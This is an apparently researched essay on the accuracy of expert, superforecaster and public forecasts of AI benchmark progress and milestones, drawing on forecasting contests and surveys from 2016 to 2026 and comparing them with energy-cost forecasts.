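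Simple trend models have forecast energy technology costs better than experts have. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared experts' and statistical models' forecasts of what energy technologies would cost in 2019. One type of model assumes that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Another, based on Wright's law, assumes that they do so each time total production doubles. The models' central forecasts were generally closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained the outcome more often. But both experts and models underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

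A formula that compounds by design can't have exponential growth bias, so the error that the models shared with the experts must have another cause. Meng and colleagues point to changes across the energy sector, including widespread new policies. Psychology or caution could explain only the experts' additional error. Caution may account for some of it, since an official body can expect more criticism for promising cheap solar power too early than for predicting it too late. But this is hard to test, and official bodies have often been too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, which doesn't fit well with general caution.

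### Confidence and feedback

The clearest weakness that professionals share with the public is overconfidence. In the British Covid survey, both groups gave a range for each answer that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the truth. The experts' ranges contained it 36 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the question, and the public's 8 to 20 percent. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 27 studies in which experienced professionals gave 90 percent ranges on matters in their own field. In every study, the ranges contained the truth less than 90 percent of the time on average.

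Forecasters often give narrow ranges, both when their forecasts are too low, as with Covid, and when they are too high, as with Ebola. A narrow range makes an ordinary miss look like a failure of understanding. If an AI expert had predicted a benchmark score of 40 percent but said it might well reach 80, a score of 75 would not have been a shock.

Professionals who get frequent feedback do better. Weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right, are well calibrated. The IEA's analysts could also compare each solar projection with the outcome, but their projections stayed low for years, perhaps because the outcomes did not change the policy assumptions behind them. Incentives also matter. Intelligence analysts were underconfident in over 3,500 geopolitical forecasts, and the researchers who scored them thought that pressure to justify mistakes might be one reason. Experts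 who appeared more often in the media tended to be more overconfident, although journalists may prefer to interview people who sound certain.

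## Forecasting tournaments on AI benchmarks

Benchmark scores suit forecasting contests because the outcome is a number that is usually known within a year or two. Forecasts in two early contests, from 2021 and 2022, were mostly too low, some by a wide margin, while those in a third, for 2025, were about right on average. But the low forecasts mostly don't look like exponential growth bias. In 2021 the forecasters expected progress to speed up, and a year later a straight-line extrapolation would have been more accurate than one of their forecasts.

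### Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform whose forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The other two test how well a system recognises actions in videos and how well it classifies images altered to fool it. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for 60 to 70 participants over four years, or about $20 per person per question.

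| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Videos | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Altered images | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The MATH and MMLU results were outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even less progress than they did.

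The small prizes may have discouraged effort, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a MATH forecast that had neither problem. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the score would pass 50 percent by 2026.

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9 percent, and forecasters expected it to rise to 12.7 percent in 2022, 21 in 2023, 31 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. The actual score in 2022 was 50.3 percent. The forecasts for later years suggest that this error was not a clear case of exponential growth bias, because the predicted yearly gains grow from about 6 points to 21, and each score is between 1.5 and 1.8 times the one before. Repeating the first gain every year would have given only 30 percent by 2025.

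The group expected roughly exponential growth, but at far too low a rate. Combining many people's answers probably did not create the curve, because if the same people had forecast every year and each had drawn a straight line from 6.9 percent, their median would also have been a straight line.

The forecasters had almost no past trend from which to work out a better rate. The benchmark was only a few months old, and Cotra and Piper quote its creators as saying that accuracy was rising very slowly as models got larger. Then Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text, raised the record from about 7 to 50 percent in one step. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If it had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high, though the forecast for 2023 would still have been far too low.

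Luck had less to do with the miss on MMLU. According to Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, DeepMind had already reached 60 percent in December 2021, so the forecast for June 2022 was too low six months before that date.

### The 2023 round

After these misses, Steinhardt urged machine learning researchers to register their own forecasts. In July 2022 he spent an hour with his research group predicting the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, and published the reasoning. Metaculus, the public forecasting website, posted the same questions, and Hypermind's forecasters could update their answers until mid-August.

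| | MATH (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Record in July 2022 | 50.3 | 67.5 |
| Straight line (another year at the past monthly gain) | 85 | 82 |
| Hypermind | 64.1 | 72.5 |
| Steinhardt | 73 | 82 |
| Metaculus | 74 | About 82 |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6 | 86.4 |

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged Metaculus's forecasts slightly better than his own and Hypermind's the worst. His forecasts were slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU, with both results near the middle of his range. Hypermind did reasonably well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside its range.

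Hypermind's MMLU forecast was hard to justify even given what people knew at the time. Minerva did much better than the record holder, Chinchilla, on the science and mathematics subjects that make up a third of the test. Taking the better model's score in each part gives 74.2 percent, already more than Hypermind's forecasters expected for the following summer. About a month before the contest closed, Steinhardt said publicly that their figure looked too low.

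Both Hypermind forecasts were below the straight line, so linear extrapolation can't explain why they were too low. The forecasters must have expected progress to slow down a lot. Steinhardt expected a milder slowdown, which is why he did well on MATH. He assumed that progress would be about 60 percent as fast as before, whereas extending the past gains would have made his forecast 15 points too high. Extending them in log-odds, which allow for the 100 percent ceiling, would have been no better, giving a forecast of about 88 percent.

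Some of the information that mattered wasn't public, and forecasters could not have worked it out by extrapolating. One participant later wrote that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before its release.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups, and the Institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), so lack of effort is a less convincing excuse for errors here than for Hypermind.

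By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score achieved | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU score achieved | 7.2 | 25.0 |
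| QuALITY score achieved | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

For the benchmarks, these figures are presumably the probability each group gave to a score at least as high as the one achieved. If so, a well-calibrated group's figures would average about 50 percent over many questions. Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts were much less surprised by the results.

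News may explain part of the difference. Minerva was just reaching 50 percent on MATH during the first stage, yet superforecasters put only a 5 percent chance on a score above 55 percent in 2024. Steinhardt notes that Minerva came out close to the first-stage deadline and that the AI experts may have heard about it in time. Superforecasters later raised their forecasts. At least one participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

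After the discussions, the experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80 percent, almost the same as Steinhardt's. But they put only a 5 percent chance on a score above 95 percent, while Steinhardt put the same chance on a score above 97.5 percent. He thinks the difference came from practice, because people new to forecasting usually make their ranges too narrow.

The tournament's participants made the opposite error about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Producing a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Forecasters who generally can't imagine fast growth would not overestimate a new industry's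 output by a factor of 30 or 60.

On all these questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better record on AI could therefore come partly from general optimism about technology, although the AI and climate experts weren't necessarily the same people. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate.

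Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than a simple rule that always predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

This doesn't mean that extending trends would have worked for AI, because the comparison covers every topic in the tournament, including many unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that hardly changed, on which simple rules do well. A forecaster who extended Steinhardt's straight line for MATH to June 2024 in the summer of 2022 would have predicted an impossible score of 120 percent.

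### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, ran its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The survey asked respondents to predict the best benchmark scores by the end of 2025, and the only reward was a possible place on a leaderboard. Most of the 421 respondents came through social media and a newsletter. Nearly three quarters said they had worked or studied in AI, though few had done so for more than five years. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

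| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

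The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, the score of a strong reference solution by a human engineer.

The forecasts differed less in quality than the table suggests. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) admit in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they gave respondents an outdated starting score for Cybench, because they didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent. If respondents had expected the same 27-point gain from the correct score, they would have forecast 72 percent, and their error would have been half as large.

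The OSWorld error is also uncertain because Epoch AI later corrected the result from 66.3 to 72.6 percent, which doubled the error. An update in July 2025 had also changed most of the benchmark's tasks, so forecasters were predicting scores on a test that had changed by December. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven original tasks, and some of the strongest models at the end of the year had no score.

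The median FrontierMath forecast of 40 percent was accurate mostly by chance, because OpenAI announced o3's score while the survey was open and the median combines forecasts made before and after the announcement. The median forecast from before it was about 30 points too low, and o3's score already exceeded it. The median from afterwards was about 10 points too high. The overall median would have been quite different if the survey had closed a month earlier or the announcement had come a month later.

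The survey roughly fits the pattern expected from linear thinking, with the one clear overestimate on SWE-bench Verified, which started closest to its ceiling. But some people who forecast very high scores on it explained them differently, saying the benchmark was on the steep part of an S-curve and would soon reach its ceiling.

The respondents judged their own uncertainty well. Between 127 and 149 people gave a usable 80 percent range for each benchmark. Depending on the benchmark, 70 to 87 percent of these ranges contained the result, much closer to the 80 percent target than the British Covid experts came. The respondents did worse on AI companies' revenue.

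Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but weren't significantly more or less accurate. Cotra, who came third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its staff members' worst benchmark forecasts were also overestimates. AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress is extremely fast.

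### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a successor survey, which closed on 25 January 2026 and asked where AI would stand at the end of the year. Cotra made similar forecasts that month and has already scored some of them.

She predicted that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale with no ceiling, would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of December, almost exactly in line with the recent trend of 15.5 points a year. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, the leading model had reached 174, a rise of 20 points in about ten months. She also forecast that METR's longest 50 percent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March this already seemed clearly too low to her.

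In *Hurtling through 2026* (August 2026), Cotra reviewed ten tasks she had listed in January. She had given AI an 80 percent chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems scored full marks in July. She had given it a 20 percent chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal, and thought it had done so "in spirit", although its explanations might still be too poor to publish. Organising a wedding for 100 guests was still far off. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted.

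Cotra notes that she picked these tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI. At the time, several people whose views she respects told her that her forecasts were probably too optimistic.

### Learning, or different forecasters

The errors in these contests shrank between 2021 and 2025, as they would if forecasters had learned from the shock of 2022. But the contests also differed in other ways. Hypermind's forecasters were mostly generalists, while AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely enough to answer an unpaid survey about it. The forecasts for 2025 were also made only about a year ahead, while those in the 2022 tournament were made two years ahead for the benchmarks and three for the Olympiad medal, which left more time for surprises.

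*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from Steinhardt's contest and follow-up that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence for improvement is weak. For the first year, Steinhardt had only his own published impressions and hallway conversations with colleagues, whereas for the second he had formal forecasts from experts who had chosen to enter a tournament with money at stake. Steinhardt suggests that selection and extra effort might explain the difference.

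Following the same forecasters over time is more informative, but there are few cases. Steinhardt expected far too little progress in 2021 but was well calibrated in 2022, after deliberately raising his MATH forecast because his earlier forecasts had been too low and Metaculus was higher. Hypermind's forecasters had seen the same results but were badly wrong about MMLU again. Cotra was somewhat too high on benchmarks in 2025 and then too low in 2026, and her errors did not shrink.

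A later panel of other experts also underestimated progress on a hard programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

### A handful of correlated benchmarks

Benchmark scores tend to rise together because the same new models are tested on all of them. GPT-4 set the MMLU record in the 2023 round, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training set the MATH record, so anyone who underestimated GPT-4 was likely to forecast too low a score on both. Epoch AI notes that FrontierMath and OSWorld scores are also quite strongly correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks in its survey.

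The 2022 tournament can prove much less if its four AI outcomes were related. If they were independent, a group with well-calibrated forecasts would have about a 4 percent chance of its probabilities averaging 24.6 percent or less, as the experts' did, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of them averaging 9.7 percent or less, as the superforecasters' did. If all four outcomes came from one surprise about language models, they count as a single observation, and the chances rise to about 25 percent and 10 percent. The true figures are somewhere in between. So there is fairly good evidence that the superforecasters expected too little of language models in 2022, but the experts might just have been unlucky.

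A tournament with more questions produced more mixed results. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI in 2019, with prizes for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored Metaculus's forecasts on the 69 that had resolved. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the resolved questions, the forecasts showed no sign of bias in either direction.

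Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI. For example, some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Still, computing power is one of the quantities in AI that most clearly grow exponentially, so a general failure to grasp compounding should have made the computing forecasts too low as well.

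The choice of benchmarks may also make forecasters look worse than they are. Organisers tend to pick tests that current systems fail and researchers care about, and AI companies then work hard to raise their scores on them. Contests are less likely to include tests that attract less effort, where scores might rise more slowly. In Steinhardt's first round, the forecasters were too optimistic only about the altered images, where a higher score means that a system is harder to fool, not that it can do something new.

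## Surveys and standing panels of AI experts

Forecasting contests attract people who like forecasting, while surveys also reach AI researchers who may never have made a forecast before. Some of the dates these researchers predicted for AI milestones have turned out to be decades too late, especially in mathematics. But rewording a question can also shift the predicted dates by decades, which suggests that many respondents weren't extrapolating any trend, linear or exponential.

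### Four surveys of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that the October 2023 survey expanded to six venues and got 2,778 responses. Over 1,000 researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026.

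Two of the questions sound almost the same. One is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave either the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, or the chance that it would happen within set numbers of years. AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

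| Survey | Responses | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. However, the respondents were mostly different people each time. The writer Scott Alexander notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that only 45 of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016.

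Questions like these give respondents little exponential growth to misjudge. To project a date from a growth trend, a respondent would need a quantity, its growth rate and a level that counts as success, and AI Impacts supplied none of them. A date that is too late could result from exponential growth bias, from misjudging how hard the problem is, or from picking a number that sounded sensible.

### The milestones from 2016

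AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. When Alexander checked the 2016 medians in 2023, he found six that were too early and six that were too late. The median was exactly right for high-school history essays (2023) and for winning at poker (2019).

The balance between early and late forecasts is somewhat uncertain. A strict count from his table gives eight dates that were too early, including three for milestones that AI reached within a year of the median. One of his tables lists two of the six "too late" cases, transcribing accented speech and reconstructing a 3D scene from video, as achieved, but the others list them as not achieved. So if the 2016 respondents erred in either direction, they expected slightly too much progress by 2023.

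The 2022 respondents did far worse on the same list. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones ahead of their median forecasts, eight of them outside their 90 percent ranges. Three had already happened before the survey. ChatGPT reached five more three months after it, though the respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years. Alexander adds that no milestone came later than expected, but the earliest median on the 2022 list was 2024, so none could have been late by 2023.

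The median forecasts may help explain why one group looked so good and the next so bad. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly 2026, ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly 2027, five years away, and another six were 2032. Alexander suspects that researchers choose a distance that sounds reasonable for a task of that difficulty, and keep using it as years pass. He compares this to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always fall about 30 years after the date of the forecast. In the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if researchers had kept the same distance.

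Someone who always says "five to ten years" about moderately hard tasks will look prescient if asked in 2016 and foolish if asked three months before ChatGPT's release. They give the same answer without projecting any growth, so their later error doesn't come from misjudging it.

The largest errors have become apparent since Alexander's check. In 2016 the median forecast was 2066 for proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals and 2051 for matching the best students in the Putnam, a North American university contest. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so it reached the first milestone about 40 years before the median date. A system that can solve such problems has almost certainly passed the Putnam standard too, about 25 years early.

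With those two added, the 2016 survey's early and late errors are still roughly balanced in number but not in size. The forecasts that were too early had been overdue for less than seven years by late 2026. The 2022 respondents did badly on ChatGPT's milestones but were much closer on mathematics, with medians of 2037 for publishable theorems and 2027 for the Putnam. Other 2016 milestones, such as assembling any Lego set, fall due at the end of 2026, and deciding whether they have been met will take some judgement.

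### A 30-year forecast that lasted 21 months

According to Todd, researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054, about 30 years away, for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Millennium problems are seven unsolved questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI's AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

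This was a huge underestimate, but it's a poor example of linear extrapolation because there was no series of Millennium problems solved by AI to extend. A forecaster could have extended benchmark scores instead, but would have had to decide what score on problems with known answers implies that AI can find a proof no mathematician has found. Thirty years is also exactly what Platt's Law predicts, so the median may reflect what sounded moderate in 2024 more than any trend in AI.

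### How wording moves the answers

In 2023 the forecast date by which machines could do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, and in 2022 it was 104 years later. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

AI Impacts asked about all occupations after asking about particular ones, which may have made respondents think of specific obstacles. Alexander thinks the main reason is that many of these researchers work on narrow problems in vision or robotics and may never have considered the question before, so they formed an opinion on the spot.

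Forecasts also depend on whether researchers are asked for a date or a probability. In 2016, researchers asked for the year by which AI would have a 50 percent chance of reaching an image-classification milestone said 2020. Those asked for the probability that AI would reach it by 2026 also said 50 percent. The second group's forecast was in effect six years later, for a milestone the first group placed only four years away. Answers in the epidemic experiments similarly depended on whether the question was "when?" or "how many?", but those questions had a known correct answer.

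AI Impacts' reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds that taking the median of the respondents' curves instead of their average changes the result a lot, though its author has very little confidence that this would be an improvement. It recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and always showing how widely individual responses vary.

Wording matters less for some questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023, three of four versions of a question about the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad gave a median of 5 percent, and the other gave 10. Five percent is also a natural answer for anyone who wants to call something unlikely but serious. For dates, though, wording has a larger effect than many of the errors that people blame on exponential growth bias. The two dates from 2023 can't both be right, and we can't tell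 which one respondents would defend.

### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a different kind of survey in June 2025. It asks the same people five or six questions a month and sets the rules for judging the answers in advance, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes. The first three rounds included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twelve of the experts had appeared on *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

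The Institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and offers prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Respondents also see past data for each question. Exponential growth bias should therefore affect these forecasts less than those from a quick survey answered from memory.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

When the panel forecast FrontierMath scores in mid-2025, the survey listed the best score so far as 19 percent, set that April. The straight line below extends the average monthly gain since June 2024, when the best score was 1 percent.

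| | End of 2025 (%) | End of 2027 (%) | End of 2030 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 34 | 77 | Over 100 |
| Median expert | 31 | 55 | 75 |
| Median member of the public | 27 | 38 | 50 |
| Best score | 40.7 | 94 (by September 2026) | |

The experts' forecasts for the end of 2025 were only slightly off, since the score was just inside the typical expert's middle range of 23 to 41 percent. Their forecasts for later years were much worse, even though part of the rise to 94 percent came from Epoch AI's corrections to the problems. Superforecasters' forecasts were similar to the experts'.

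The median expert predicted a marked slowdown, starting almost at once. Expected gains were about 17 points a year until the end of 2025, then 12 points a year, then fewer than 7. The slowdown also appears in log-odds, where the expected yearly gain falls from about 0.9 to 0.5 and then 0.3. The forecasts were below the straight line at every date, so linear extrapolation can't explain the experts' error.

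The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, the hard programming benchmark from the last section, proved too low even sooner. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, which was more than double the median expert's forecast of 14 percent for 2026 and matched the forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53 percent.

Scores on this benchmark move in large steps, however, because the set on which GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent had only 15 problems. The model solved five. When the panel answered, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems, according to a note beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's post. A forecast of 14 percent is about two problems. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but three extra problems in one model release don't show what growth curve they had in mind.

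The panel's forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems are harder to fault. In 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by the end of 2027, rising to 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. A single success does not refute a 10 percent forecast. A quarter of the experts said 20 percent or more for 2027, and another quarter said 3 percent or less. Some forecasts were low because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which several panelists took to rule out the early dates.

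### Time horizons and the old growth rate

The panel's clearest evidence comes from forecasts of METR's 80 percent time horizon, because it has no upper limit. On 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public.

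The experts' central forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, implies a doubling time of 7.1 months, almost exactly METR's long-run figure for the 50 percent horizon. If the horizon had doubled over the previous seven months, extending that growth in a straight line would have given only about 2.4 hours. The central forecast therefore accounts correctly for compounding, however the experts arrived at it.

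On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With that one release, the horizon had grown by nearly as much as the experts expected for the whole year. Todd had forecast about 6 hours, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months, and in October he thought this was on track. If he is right, the experts made a growth-rate error by compounding along the older, slower trend.

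They also said when they expected the horizon to reach 8 hours. This forecast gives a date for a set horizon instead of a horizon for a set date, so it allows the comparison across dates that most AI surveys don't. The table extends each group's forecast for 2026 both by compounding at the rate it implies and by adding the same number of hours each year.

| | Forecast for end of 2026 | 8 hours by compounding | 8 hours by straight line | Median date given for 8 hours |
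|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2027 | 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' date fits linear growth, which exponential growth bias would produce, but it also fits a mild slowdown. The experts' date is too late even for linear growth, so they either expected growth to slow sharply after 2026 or answered the two questions separately, without noticing that the answers conflict. The second explanation is plausible, given how much wording moved the dates in the AI Impacts surveys. The median answers to the two questions may also come from different people.

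The Institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that it would arrive before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a central date of 2050. Superforecasters gave a central date of 2047.

Because the panel keeps the same members, its surveys can show whether people change their minds. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale on which electricity is an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the two groups.

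### Todd's comparison of four groups

Todd's October 2026 ranking relies heavily on the panel. In it, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have forecast well.

The difference between experts and superforecasters is smaller than this ranking implies. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups' forecasts on questions where a higher or lower answer clearly means more AI progress. The forecasts did not differ significantly in 69 percent of the comparisons. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26 percent and more in 4 percent. For the time horizon, they expected slightly more progress than experts.

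The kind of expertise also made little difference. Computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. This fits poorly with the idea that experience with logarithmic charts protects people from the bias, since people who build AI systems presumably see more of those charts than economists do. It also suggests that not everyone in the industry shares company leaders' optimism.

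The leaders are the hardest group to score because they choose what to predict and seldom define it. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk's statement from December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and Amodei's from January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. On most readings, no such system existed by Musk's date. The leaders would look more than slightly too optimistic if scored on these statements, but might not if scored on mathematics.

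One of Todd's examples also looks different once a later revision to the starting figure is included. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. But the survey had told panelists that the share in November 2024 was 2 percent, and the researchers who made that estimate later revised it to about 4.1 percent. The panel therefore expected the share to double in about a year, while by the revised figures it grew by roughly 40 percent. The forecast was too low because the panel was given too low a starting figure, even though it overestimated the growth rate.

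The groups forecast the wider economy better. Todd says most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none.

### Who answers, and which questions resolve early

Most researchers invited to take these surveys don't respond. AI Impacts got a response from 21 percent of the researchers it contacted in 2016 and 17 percent in 2022. Murphy and colleagues list about 4,000 people in the full sampling pool for their panel, of whom 280 (7 percent) took part. Most of the other panelists presumably joined on someone's recommendation.

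*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may disproportionately attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. If so, the majority who didn't respond expected even less progress, and the surveys understate how much the profession as a whole underestimated progress. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023, which is somewhat reassuring.

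The panel has two known imbalances, which probably bias its results in opposite directions. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about advanced AI, made up 28 percent of respondents but 14 percent of the original invitees. Employees of leading AI labs made up 8 percent of respondents but 18 percent of invitees. Murphy and colleagues gave underrepresented groups more weight and found that the main results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how closely people follow the news about AI.

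A more serious problem is that long-range forecasts can be proved wrong early in only one direction. Suppose researchers predict that AI will reach some milestone in 2054. If AI reaches it in 2026, everyone will know then that the forecast was too late. If AI won't reach it until 2090, nobody can show that the forecast was too early until 2054 has passed. Even a well-calibrated group will therefore see some of its long-range forecasts proved wrong in the first few years, and all of those will have underestimated progress.

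Forecasts for a fixed date can mislead in the same way before that date arrives. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, discusses one such forecast in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In early 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. By July several systems had probably matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That early result attracts attention now. The median expert forecast that driverless cars will provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27 percent at the end of 2024. This forecast may turn out far too high, but it will attract little attention before 2030.

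The same caution applies to the panel's broad scenarios. Members gave "rapid progress" by 2030 an average of 23 percent, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported as the chance of that scenario. But the question asked what share of panelists would choose it as the best description. A member who is certain that 23 percent of colleagues will choose "rapid" thinks the majority will choose something else. A comment on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the Institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out.

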